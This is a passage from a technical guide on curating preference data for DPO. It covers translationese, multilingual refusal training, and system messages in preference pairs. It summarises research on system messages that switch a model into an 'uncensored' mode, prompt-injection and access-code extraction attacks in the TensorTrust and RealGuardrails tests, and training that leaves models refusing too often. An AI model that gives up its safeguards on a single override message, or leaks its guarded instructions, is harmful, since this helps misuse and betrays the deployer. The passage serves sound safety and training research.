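The clearest measurements of lost fluency come from two studies, one Norwegian and one Swedish. Both test SFT on translated answers, not DPO on translated preference pairs. SFT has no rejected answer to cancel out translationese, so it probably passes on more of it than DPO does when both answers are translated.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) trained two chat models from one Norwegian base model, NorMistral 11B, using the same translated prompts. The first learned by SFT on translations of the dataset's English answers. The second, which never trained on a translated answer, had a short SFT stage on 1,000 English conversations and then learned from its own Norwegian answers by reinforcement learning. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge graded them with the original English answer for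 reference.

Five native speakers then compared the fluency of the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The on-policy model's win rate was 67.5%, counting a tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so the on-policy model won roughly half outright and lost about one in six. According to Samuel and colleagues, most of the difference came from occasional traces of translationese in the SFT model's answers.

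The two models differed in training method as well as in training text, so this comparison alone can't show that the translations did the damage. A further experiment comes closer. It uses an automatic fluency score that agreed with the native speakers in 85.5% of the cases where they had a clear preference. With the short SFT stage in English, the final model scored 94.2. With the same 1,000 conversations translated into Norwegian, it scored 91.0. So 31 training steps on translated text left a trace that the later reinforcement learning did not remove. (More English also cost something, since four passes through the English conversations gave 92.8.)

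A better translator reduces the damage to fluency. The table shows fluency scores after SFT on versions of the main dataset translated by five systems. The on-policy model scored 92.2 on the same scale.

| Translation model | Parameters | Fluency after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 billion | 85.7 |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4 |
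| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2 |

The last score may be too low. The scorer was trained in part to mark down text that OPUS models had translated to English and back, so it may be especially sensitive to their style.

Kunz tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to a natural Swedish sentence than to a version translated too literally. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on Scandinavian text did so for 110 of 134 pairs (82.1%), but for only 80 (59.7%) after instruction tuning on data that GPT-3.5 had translated from English. Its score on a test of set idioms fell from 94.1% to 88.9%. Its score on a test of scrambled and missing words barely changed, from 98.6% to 98.2%, so a curator who checked only grammar would have missed the decline.

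Kunz tested two much smaller models, of 135 million parameters, throughout training. Their preference for natural Swedish dropped early and ended at 50%, no better than guessing. Because the drop came early, using less translated data may not help much. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, instructed to write idiomatically, did the translation, and a manual check of 20 conversations had found little obvious translationese.

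But there was no comparison with instruction data written in Swedish. The translated conversations were also formal and technical, which Kunz suggests contributed to the drop. The Norwegian experiment with the 1,000 conversations had a better control and a much smaller loss, though the two scales aren't comparable.

### Answers written directly in the language

Having a model answer in the target language is the best default for most curators, but it does not keep out translationese entirely. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for each language to distinguish original European Parliament speeches from human translations. The classifiers used only surface features, such as common words, sentence length and grammatical patterns, and were over 99% accurate in German and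 Spanish. The researchers then had two models write similar speeches directly in each language and counted how many were classified as translations.

| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| Spanish | 56.6% | 34.7% |

The classifier also labeled some of the models' English as translated, so part of these figures may reflect machine writing in general, or quirks of the dataset. On a cleaner set of speeches by confirmed native speakers, it flagged little or no English, and the German figures were still 18 to 26 percentage points above the English ones. Greek and Pashto scored lower than German and Spanish, perhaps because models see less translated text in those languages. Both models are well behind current ones, which may do better.

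People notice fewer signs of translation than the classifier detects. In a small sample, a native speaker flagged none of Gemini's German sentences and 37.5% of Llama's, probably three out of eight. The models mostly avoid conspicuous words that are typical of translated German, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"). They use *auch* ("also") less often than German speakers do, but nobody would notice that from reading one answer.

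DPO can still learn such a difference because it adds up small tendencies over thousands of pairs. If one model supplies every chosen answer, as GPT-4 did in the first Dutch dataset for GEITje, that model's characteristic phrasing is always on the chosen side.

LLM judges can also introduce a preference for translated-sounding text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o choose between a human text and the same text after machine translation into another language and back. They used 200 texts in each of 30 languages, showed each pair in both orders, and counted only consistent verdicts. GPT-4o seldom preferred the machine version in languages with plenty of training data, but did so much more often in languages with little. The human texts came from Belebele, a benchmark that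 is itself translated, so the test mainly compares human translation with machine translation. Even so, a curator working in a language with little training data can't assume that a judge will mark down clumsy phrasing.

This seems to conflict with the Norwegian study, where the judge's fluency made no difference. Samuel and colleagues tried eight judges with fluency scores from 39 to 84, and the models they trained all scored between 92 and 94. This is probably because all the answers came from one fluent model, so a biased judge had few clumsy answers to prefer. When the answers come from several models or translators, a judge that prefers translationese has more chances to choose it.

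Showing a judge the English original may make it worse at rating the quality of the translated language. Kunz and colleagues took Swedish translations by a person and by an older translation system, and measured which version had the higher probability under each of 16 small models. Given only the Swedish, seven models favoured the human version in more than half of cases. With the English sentence in the prompt, none did. Adding earlier lines of the dialogue raised the share, but usually not above half. These results are probabilities rather than a judge's verdicts, but they are a reason to rate the quality of the language without showing the English text.

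### Norms, facts and refusals

Even a fluent translation keeps the assumptions behind the English labels. Suppose a 19-year-old asks about buying beer for a party. The chosen answer explains that this is illegal, and the rejected one gives shopping tips. The label is right in the United States, but in the Netherlands, where the age limit is 18, the chosen answer is wrong and the translated pair trains a Dutch model to refuse a legal request.

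Differences in formality are harder to spot. English has one word for "you", while Dutch has the informal *je* and the formal *u*, so the person who labelled the English pair expressed no preference between them. If the translator uses *u* more often in the chosen answers, perhaps because those are longer and more careful, DPO will train the model to be formal. The curator can check for this by counting *je* and *u* in the chosen and rejected answers.

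Standard evaluations may not reveal such problems. Dang and colleagues evaluated open-ended requests on a test set that, by design, excludes prompts with cultural or geographic references. This makes comparison across 23 languages fairer, but a model's score would not drop if it tended to give American legal advice in Turkish.

Refusals are the best-studied case. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built pairs in 12 European languages in which the chosen answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. They had models generate the prompts and answers in each language, so translationese plays little part. They used DPO to train two Llama models, whose tendency to refuse had been disabled, on four mixes of languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer, averaged over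 all 12 languages.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| All 12 equally | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The paper describes the balanced mix as the safest for both models, but its figures show this only for the larger one. For the smaller model, the balanced mix had the highest rate of harmful answers of the four. The English-only set did worst for the larger model, especially in low-resource languages, where harmful answers averaged 9.1% and reached 19.8% in Slovenian. That set also had a twelfth as many pairs as the balanced one, which may explain some of its poor result.

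English-only training looks good for the smaller model partly because it made the model reply in English more often. The share of answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. This is a reason for caution about the prediction that training changes little about traits both answers share. Both answers in every pair were in English, yet the model moved towards English on other prompts. This is probably because training made particular English refusals more likely, and the model then used them whatever the language of the question.

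To check for side effects, Krasnodębska and colleagues had an LLM judge rate fluency and correctness on 50 everyday prompts per language. In the smaller model, both dropped more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The balanced mix preserved correctness in low-resource languages better than English-only data did, and fluency was similar. Leaving English out hurt both fluency and correctness in high-resource languages. In the larger model, fluency improved under most mixes, but correctness usually declined. Scores on a multilingual knowledge exam hardly changed for either model.

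These experiments show how far a refusal standard transfers from one language to another, but they don't test whether it suits each country. For all 12 languages, they used the same 14 categories of harm, including defamation and elections, where national laws differ. The pairs also contain only harmful requests, and the reported tests don't count needless refusals. A curator who adds such pairs should also include harmless requests on the same topics, with the helpful answer marked as chosen.

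### The case for translated data

Most languages have almost no preference data written by native speakers, so many curators must either translate data or train on English alone and hope that the preferences transfer. Dang and colleagues found that some do. Their model trained only on English pairs beat its starting model in up to 46.3% of comparisons in languages it had not trained on. (Ties count separately, so a rate below 50% can still be a lead.) Spreading the same 50,000 prompts over five languages raised this to as much as 54.9%, again in languages outside the training set.

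Covering all 23 languages with 50,000 prompts raised the average win rate under DPO from 43.3% to 47.0%. All the non-English prompts and half of the answers were machine translations, so data made largely by translation helped. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers did better than DPO. In the comparison with the widest gap, its win rate was 54.4% and DPO's was 43.8%.

The Norwegian results also partly support translation. The model trained on translated answers beat Mistral Nemo, an off-the-shelf multilingual chat model, in 87.5% of the fluency comparisons. Most of that lead probably came from the trained model's base, which had seen much more Norwegian beforehand. But SFT on good translations had not ruined its Norwegian, and a third of its answers were as fluent as those of the on-policy model.

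If both the prompts and the answers need translating, the same strong system should translate the chosen and rejected answers, and the curator should skip any SFT on the chosen answers. Pairing a translated answer with a native one is safe only if the translated answer is usually the rejected one. Where accuracy matters more than style, as in mathematics, some loss of idiom may be acceptable if the language would otherwise not be covered at all.

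Before training, a curator can compare how often the 50 or so most common function words appear in the chosen and rejected answers. If a simple classifier can tell the two sides apart from those counts alone, DPO can learn the same difference. The difference may come from length or register instead of translation, so the next step is for the curator and a native speaker to read sentences containing the words that best separate the two sides.

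## Adding system messages to preference pairs

A Dutch bank may want its assistant to address customers with the formal *u*, while the developer of a homework app may prefer the informal *je*. Preference pairs without system messages can't teach one model to do both, because marking the formal answers as chosen trains it to be formal with everyone. A system message can make the preference conditional. The curator prepares each answer in both forms, then marks the formal one as chosen when the system message specifies formal language and the informal one when it specifies informal language.

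Adding a system message doesn't change the loss function. The message $s$ goes before the prompt $x$, so DPO compares $\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s,x)$, and "chosen" means better for this prompt under this message. The pairs determine whether the model learns to use the message.

### Four designs

A curator can leave system messages out, put the same one in front of every pair, vary them, or use opposing messages that reverse which response is preferred.

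| Design | Example | What the pairs reward |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The prompt alone | One kind of answer |
| Same message | Every pair begins with an instruction to avoid harmful content | One kind of answer, whether or not the message asks for it |
| Varied messages | Each pair has its own message, and the rejected answer suits a different one | Answers that fit the message |
| Opposed messages | Each pair appears twice, with opposite messages and the answers swapped | Answers that fit the message |

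The weakness of a single message follows from the loss. Take a prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, and let $m(s)$ be the implicit reward margin of the safe answer over the unsafe one after message $s$. Message $s_1$ asks for safe answers and $s_0$ for uncensored ones. The two margins can always be written as

$$m(s_1)=a+b,\qquad m(s_0)=a-b$$

where $a$ is the model's general shift towards the safe answer and $b$ is the part that depends on the message. If the data contain only $s_1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(a+b)$. If they also contain the swapped pair under $s_0$, the average loss is

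$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(b+a)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(b-a)$$

| What the model has learned | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, $s_1$ only | Loss, both messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Safe answers under both messages | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| Safe answers under $s_1$, no change under $s_0$ | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Safe answers under $s_1$, unsafe ones under $s_0$ | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

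If the data contains only the safety message, three very different models have the same loss, and training may produce any of them, depending on what the network learns most easily. If the data contains both messages, a general shift towards safe answers raises the loss, as it does for a tied pair included in both orders.

Varied messages have a similar effect on average, as long as no kind of answer is chosen more often than it is rejected across the dataset.

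### What a single safety message did

*Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) compared a single safety system message with opposed system messages. The models were OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral (7 billion parameters) and SOLAR-Instruct (10.7 billion). To make the preference pairs, a model criticised an uncensored answer to each prompt and rewrote it as a safe one.

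Gallego trained the baseline with DPO on these pairs, using a system message for a helpful yet harmless assistant and always marking the safe answer as chosen. Configurable Safety Tuning (CST) added a second copy of each pair, with the answers swapped and a system message describing the model as an uncensored assistant. GPT-4 then classified the models' answers to harmful requests. Each score is the share of answers that followed the system message.

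| Model and training | Safety message | Uncensored message |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, before | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| OpenHermes, DPO with the safety message | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| OpenHermes, CST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR, before | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| SOLAR, DPO with the safety message | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOLAR, CST | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The baseline's training data never contained the uncensored message, yet training changed the model's behaviour more under that message than under the safety message. So when every pair has the same system message, what the model learns also carries over to other messages. A curator who adds "be concise" to every pair and marks the shorter answer as chosen should expect shorter answers even when a different message asks for detail.

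A further experiment added pairs in which the system message asked for either an honest assistant or a fictional persona. Even with these pairs on other subjects, plain DPO still scored only 0.12 and 0.00 under the uncensored message. CST averaged 0.98 and 0.96 over the four kinds of message.

Only the large differences between scores are trustworthy. The paper doesn't give the size of its test set, but every score in the table is a multiple of 1/26 after rounding, which suggests 26 prompts. The untrained SOLAR model's score under the uncensored message also differed between experiments: it was 0.65 in the main one and 0.38 in the one with added pairs. GPT-4's classifications were accurate on held-out examples (an F1 score of 99.2%), but they cover only whether an answer was safe or uncensored, not its quality. Both models are also small and several generations old.

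Gallego tested the models with the same two safety messages used in training, so the results don't show how the models respond to a reworded message or to no message.

### How the preference spreads to other prompts

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread directly, with the condition in the prompt instead of the system message. It started from answers that broke part of an instruction but were otherwise sound, such as one with three bullet points where the prompt asked for two. Qwen3-4B-Instruct corrected its own answers with hints from a Gemini model, which gave 1,443 ordinary pairs with the corrected answer as the chosen one.

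For some pairs, Gemini also wrote a new prompt that the faulty answer satisfied, so that the same two answers could be used with their ranking reversed. The researchers then checked the implicit reward margins on 146 held-out pairs under both the original and the new prompt.

| Training data | Right order, original prompt | Right order, matching prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,443 ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
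| The same, with 282 of them duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| The same, plus 282 pairs with mechanically reversed constraints | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| The same, plus 282 pairs with matching prompts | 100.0% | 62.3% |

The implicit reward margin is zero before training, so a score of 6.8% means ordinary DPO moved the model toward the wrong answer on 93% of the matching prompts. The model may still answer those prompts correctly if its original preference for the right answer was strong enough to outweigh the change.

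The reversed pairs mostly cancelled this unwanted movement. The average margin under matching prompts was −0.349 with ordinary pairs and 0.011 with the reversed pairs added, which is close to its value before training. The margin under the original prompts also fell, from 0.540 to 0.292, but the order there remained correct. Pairs built and checked by a different model, Kimi K2.6, gave almost the same result, and human annotators agreed with the reversed labels in 99% of 200 cases.

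The effect also appeared in ordinary use. On the third turn of conversations in eight languages, the model followed 69.5% of instructions before training, 66.1% after ordinary DPO and 70.5% after training with the reversed pairs. The average length of answers to one set of instructions grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920 under ordinary DPO, but only to 2,565 with the reversed pairs. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the matching prompts so that they no longer fitted the answers, the third-turn score was still 68.3%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from restraining training in general, as tied pairs do.

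A curator needs to reverse only some of the pairs. One reversed pair for every five ordinary ones was enough here, and raising the share to three in ten lowered the score on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, from 35.5% to 32.8%. Most rejected answers can't be reversed anyway, and a false answer should stay rejected under any system message. The researchers excluded factual errors, unsafe content and incomplete answers, which left only 316 candidates out of 2,428 near misses.

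### Should a message be able to switch safety off?

Gallego argues that developers who build on an open model should be able to adjust its safety behaviour to suit their own use. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of game studios, whose scripts contain violence, and trainers who teach staff to recognise harassment. In one of the paper's tests, a system message for a public prosecutor's office allowed discussion of bias in the selection of victims. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still refused to answer when asked why all the targets in a case were male students of colour, even with five worked examples in its instructions.

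The objection to an uncensored mode is that the model's safety then depends on whoever writes the system message, which can be anyone if the weights are downloadable. People who have the weights can also remove refusals by further training, so the danger isn't new, but the mode reduces the work to typing one sentence.

*Controllable Safety Alignment* takes a more careful approach. Its preference pairs contain detailed descriptions of what a particular customer allows. A game studio's description, for instance, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Only authorised people at the customer's organisation, not end users, may propose a description, and the model's provider reviews and edits it. These safeguards require the provider to host the model.

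The paper also scores models in a way that suits conditional safety. A judge rates each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the rating becomes negative if the answer breaks the rules. A refusal scores zero. Under Gallego's scoring, by contrast, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for the safety message, as SOLAR did after plain DPO.

A general "uncensored" system message is hard to justify in a model that anyone can download. Narrow permissions are easier to defend, and the curator can also set limits that no system message removes. This requires pairs in which the message grants broad permission but the chosen answer still refuses a request that no deployment should allow. For such requests, it helps if the model carries the preference for refusal over to other system messages.

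### Opposed messages for style

Opposing system messages raise fewer problems when they concern style. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) extended the method from two opposite settings to three levels for each of four writing styles. Each style had a rubric, a written standard for scoring. One rubric favored fragmented, absurd prose, so a conventional film review would score low and a nonsensical one very high.

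Two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, wrote answers intended to get a low, moderate or extremely high score. They also condensed each rubric and target score into a system message of two or three sentences. Any two answers to the same task with different targets formed two preference pairs, one in each order. As a check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers out of 100. Answers written to get a low score averaged 14 for DeepSeek-R1 and 23 for o3-mini, and those written to get an extremely high score averaged 96 and 98.

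Gallego trained five models on 900 such pairs. The table shows how often the judge's score fell in the band the system message specified, and the rank correlation between scores and targets.

| Model | In the right band, before | After | Rank correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 77% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Rocinante 12B | 55% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
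| Phi-4 14B | 68% | 77% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The high correlations before training show that the models could already identify the direction each system message called for. Phi-4's correlation hardly changed with training, so it mainly learned how far to shift its writing in that direction. The bands also matter because a score counts as extremely high only above 92.5, so a model that writes slightly too conventionally will often miss that band.

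This is useful for a curator who wants to control a model's style through system messages, and 900 pairs is a small dataset. But the test used the same system messages as the training data, so the study can't show whether the models would follow a message about a fifth style. It also can't show how much the reversed pairs contributed, because no run used each pair in only one order.

### Training on many different messages

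In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model follow system messages it had never seen. They took 65,653 instructions from existing preference datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each, for a total of 196,956. Each message combines preferences about style, the reader's background knowledge, how informative the answer should be, and harmlessness. For a question about comparing the lengths of two strings in Python, one message says the audience knows basic programming and wants to see several solutions.

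GPT-4 Turbo then answered each instruction under each of its three system messages. To form a preference pair, the researchers picked one message and used the answer written for it as chosen and an answer written for one of the other two as rejected. Both answers come from the same strong model and respond to the same instruction, so they should differ mainly in how well they fit the message. This method produces labels with little effort, but nobody rated the pairs, and an answer written for one message can suit another just as well.

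The resulting dataset is the Multifaceted Collection. Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on it to produce Janus, which they tested on 921 new system messages that people had checked. Human evaluators rated Janus's answer better than Mistral 7B Instruct's, or rated both good, in 75.2% of comparisons. Against an early version of GPT-4, the figure was 66.4%. A language model had also helped write the test messages, so they resemble the training messages more than messages written by an unrelated person would.

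Most of the improvement came from SFT. GPT-4 Turbo gave Mistral 7B Instruct 3.93 on a five-point scale. A version of Janus trained by SFT on a third of the data scored 4.14, and DPO on the preference pairs raised that to 4.24.

Lee and colleagues also compared several ways of using messages in SFT:

| Message in training | Answers in training | Score under new messages (of 5) | MT-Bench (of 10) |
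|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Default message | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Written for varied messages | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied messages | Written for those messages | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Training with a default system message did not help the model follow new ones. Training on answers written for varied system messages helped a little even when the messages were removed, perhaps because those answers were better or more detailed. It helped more when the messages were included. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the messages and answers and graded the results, so the scores partly measure how closely a model imitates GPT-4 Turbo.

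Researchers still use the preference pairs. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) trained a small scoring module on about 65,000 of them and used it to steer other models' word choices without changing their weights. Llama 3.1 8B's average on the same kind of test rose from 3.91 to 4.32 when the module was combined with a second signal, which compares a model's predictions with and without the system message. The pairs evidently contain usable information about whether an answer follows its system message.

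Kim and colleagues point out that reward models usually take the system message, prompt and answer as one continuous text, so the system message may have little influence on the score. A curator using a reward model to rate pairs can check this by swapping system messages among a few hundred pairs and scoring the answers again. If the scores barely change, they don't reflect how well the answers follow the system message.

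### When the user contradicts the system message

The system messages in the Multifaceted Collection never conflict with what the user wants. In practice, system messages often do, for example when a customer asks a company's sales assistant for help with a television subscription. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the RealGuardrails dataset for such cases, using 1,850 system messages people had written for assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. In one, the model plays Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who communicates only through quacks and actions.

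For each system message, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly five user messages that fit it and five that conflict with it. In one conflicting message, the user orders Carlos to speak English and reveal his true identity. GPT-4o answered all the user messages, with access to tools such as web search.

The researchers built 9,968 preference pairs from 1,000 of the system messages. They used GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses. For the rejected responses, Mistral 7B Instruct wrote three answers to each user message, and Claude picked the worst. The DPO training data also included 10,000 pairs from the Multifaceted Collection and 10,000 in which the rejected answer came from a version of the request with looser constraints.

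The table shows pass rates for three models after SFT and after further DPO training. Mu and colleagues held out 14 system messages for the handwritten and distractor tests. The handwritten tests include direct conflicts between user and system messages, while the distractor tests fill the conversation with examples of an unrelated task. System-Rules and TensorTrust include deliberate attacks, and System-IFEval puts checkable constraints in the system message without conflict.

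| Test | Llama 3 8B, SFT | With DPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | With DPO | Olmo 2 7B, SFT | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 46.0% | 64.9% | 37.7% | 56.9% | 31.0% | 45.6% |
| Distractors | 24.6% | 66.7% | 31.5% | 74.0% | 26.4% | 49.0% |
| System-Rules | 72.9% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 76.9% | 69.5% |
| TensorTrust | 73.1% | 77.1% | 63.9% | 54.9% | 64.1% | 68.8% |
| System-IFEval | 59.4% | 77.9% | 53.8% | 68.7% | 44.5% | 64.9% |

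DPO helped a lot with realistic conflicts and distractions, but little or not at all against attacks. Qwen's average on TensorTrust fell, even though it improved on one part of the test. In this test, the system message contains an access code, and the model should admit only users who give it. After DPO, Qwen resisted 75.8% of attempts to get in without the code, up from 35.8%. But it admitted only 49.0% of users who gave the right code, down from 84.5%, and it kept the code secret in 40.0% of attempts to extract it, down from 71.4%.

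The attack results probably reflect what was in the data. The SFT mixture contained 12,541 examples of prompt injection, in which a user's text tries to override the system message, while the preference data had no source of such examples. When the researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SFT alone raised its TensorTrust score from 55.5% to 77.1%, and DPO alone lowered it to 46.9%. The distractor score instead fell from 61.9% to 29.2% after SFT alone and rose to 83.3% after DPO alone. Using both gave good results on both tests, with 78.5% on TensorTrust and 81.0% on distractors.

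The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the RealGuardrails pairs, which made up only a third of the preference data. Their labels also follow a blanket rule, like those of Intel's Orca pairs, so some of the gain may come from better answers in general. Mu and colleagues don't describe checking whether the chosen answers obeyed their system messages, and GPT-4o itself passed only 65.3% of the handwritten tests and 54.6% of the distractor tests. After DPO, Llama 3 8B did better than GPT-4o on the distractor tests, which fits the earlier evidence that training on pairs can make a model's answers better than the chosen ones it learned from. A curator who builds similar data should still remove pairs in which the chosen answer breaks a rule.

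### Writing an answer under a message, then leaving the message out

A system message can also help produce a better chosen answer for a pair that doesn't include the message. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, did this for refusals when they trained Index-1.9B-Chat, a small Chinese and English model from the video platform Bilibili. They needed pairs with a refusal as the chosen answer and the model's own unsafe answer as the rejected one.

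They first tried refusals from a human-written collection. One reply to a question about making a computer virus apologises, declines to answer for now and invites another question. The alternative was to use a system message telling the model to refuse, then use the refusal it wrote. In that refusal, the model says specifically that it can't give steps or guidance for creating viruses. The aim is for the model to refuse such requests without being told to, so the training prompt has to omit the instruction.

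Li and colleagues chose the model's own refusals over the human-written ones, which had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a low probability. They report that training towards the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while training towards its own refusals avoided both problems. This is plausible because DPO has to change the model more when the target text is improbable, and a stock apology fits harmless questions as well as harmful ones, so the model can easily learn to use it everywhere. But they give no refusal rates or other figures for the comparison, so a curator should treat the method as a good idea to test rather than an established result.

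The method works for other traits too. A curator who wants shorter answers can use a system message to ask the model for them, have a judge confirm that the short answers are still good, and pair them with the model's usual long answers, again leaving the system message out of the pairs.

Leaving out the system message can also teach a model unintended behaviour. The usual binarised version of UltraFeedback omits the system messages that the models were given when they wrote their answers. The "Confidence: 95%" in the tied pair about Ninette de Valois was probably a response to one of them. Without the instruction, the pair trains the model to add confidence figures that nobody requested. If a dataset omits the system messages behind its answers, the curator should either restore them or search the answers for traces of them.

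### Adding messages to an existing dataset

Curators need to add system messages before anyone rates the answers. If a curator adds "answer in one sentence" to a pair that has already been rated, and the chosen answer has four paragraphs, the label is probably wrong. The judge needs to see the message when scoring, and the minimum margin should apply to those scores, because the same two answers can score almost equally under one message and very differently under another.

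The Dutch version of the Orca pairs follows half of this advice. Vanroy had GPT-4 translate each English system message together with the user's message, and gave both translations to the two models that wrote the answers. The answers therefore respond to the system message, but the labels were assigned without regard to it and haven't been checked. A curator should rate the 9,437 training pairs before using them.

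Translated system messages need their own checks. Many system messages in the English Orca data begin with "You are an AI assistant". The Dutch translation naturally contains "AI-assistent", one of the phrases that the Dutch filters search for. Such filters should run only on the answers, or they will delete pairs because of a good system message. A translated message can also lose its meaning in the same ways as a translated prompt.

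Some pairs should have no system message, because many users will never write one. Janus was trained with a message in every example and lost only a little quality when tested without them, so such a dataset isn't necessarily harmful. Pairs without a message matter more when the dataset contains opposed messages, which leave the model without a clear default. If the bank's *u* and the homework app's *je* are each chosen half the time, adding a third copy of some pairs, with no message and the preferred default marked as chosen, teaches the model which form to use when there is no message.

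System messages used for testing should not appear in the training data. Splitting the dataset by pair isn't enough if the same message appears on both sides of the split. A useful test set contains reworded training messages, messages about traits the training data never mentioned, messages that ask for the opposite of what the training data favoured, and prompts without a message. Gallego's baseline would have passed a test with only the safety message, because the damage appeared only under the opposite one. A control run on the same pairs without messages can then show whether the messages made a difference.

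The training text must match the chat template, the fixed format in which a model receives messages. Llama 3's template marks the system message with its own tokens. The Mistral template that Lee and colleagues used puts it at the start of the user's turn, and a template published with DeepSeek R1 puts it before the conversation with no marker. If a curator trains with one format and deploys with another, the model may treat the instruction as something the user said. The simplest check is to print a few pairs using the deployment template and confirm that the system message is in the right place. The printout also gives the new token counts, which matter because a long system message can push the end of an answer past the training length limit.

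## Testing what a curation choice changed

A filter usually changes several properties of a dataset at once. Requiring a wider rating margin also leaves fewer pairs, and those pairs may cover different tasks, contain shorter answers or come from other models. Any of these changes could explain a difference in the trained model. For example, the first version of UltraMix lost part of its task mix, and the model trained on it was worse at following instructions. A study of Direct Nash Optimization is a good example to work through because it reports most of these side effects alongside its results.

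### A margin sweep in which everything moves

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) treats preference tuning as a game between two models, each trying to write the answer a judge prefers. In practice, it is DPO repeated in rounds, with fresh answers from the model each time. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, ran three rounds on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o added one more and rated them all from 0 to 6. Each answer rated 5 or 6 was paired, as the chosen answer, with every answer that scored lower by at least a minimum margin.

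One experiment raised that minimum from 1 to 5. The win rates are against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Mean rating of rejected answers | Chosen answers by GPT-4o | Output length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 30.5% | 2,978 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 30.0% | 2,931 | 37.7% | 42.9% |
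| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 37.6% | 2,619 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 38.1% | 2,551 | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 35.2% | 2,542 | 38.1% | 41.9% |

The untrained model had a length-controlled win rate of 31.7%, so all five runs improved on it. The flat result across margins can also come from effects that cancel out, so it doesn't show that the margin is irrelevant or that 1,815 pairs are as useful for training as 148,764. Wide margins should leave fewer mislabeled pairs, but they also leave less data to train on. Each training step used 32 pairs, so 1,815 pairs fill only 57 steps. The study's usual settings raise the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, so the run with a margin of 5 may never have reached the full rate. A cap of 2,000 steps per round could have shortened the largest run, but it wouldn't have affected the smallest.

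The kind of answer that was rejected also changed. The rating scale gives the first point for text that reads as an answer at all and the second for relevance, so an answer with a score near 1 is broken or off topic. But GPT-4o wrote the rejected answer in 923 of the 1,815 pairs with the widest margins. GPT-4o seldom writes that badly, so some of these low scores are probably rating errors, which collect at the widest margins as UltraFeedback's mistaken scores of 10 did.

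Other choices in the study mattered more than the margin. A run with different scripts but the same margin of 2 had a length-controlled win rate of 43.9%, 6.2 points above the run in the table. Win rates against an older GPT-4 differed by 5 to 10 points between the two learning rates that Tsai and colleagues tried.

The sweep also has no unfiltered run. Even a margin of 1 removes ties, because the ratings are whole numbers, and every run applied the floor of 5 on chosen answers. The experiment therefore compares five filters with one another but not with unfiltered data.

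### How much of a difference is chance

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

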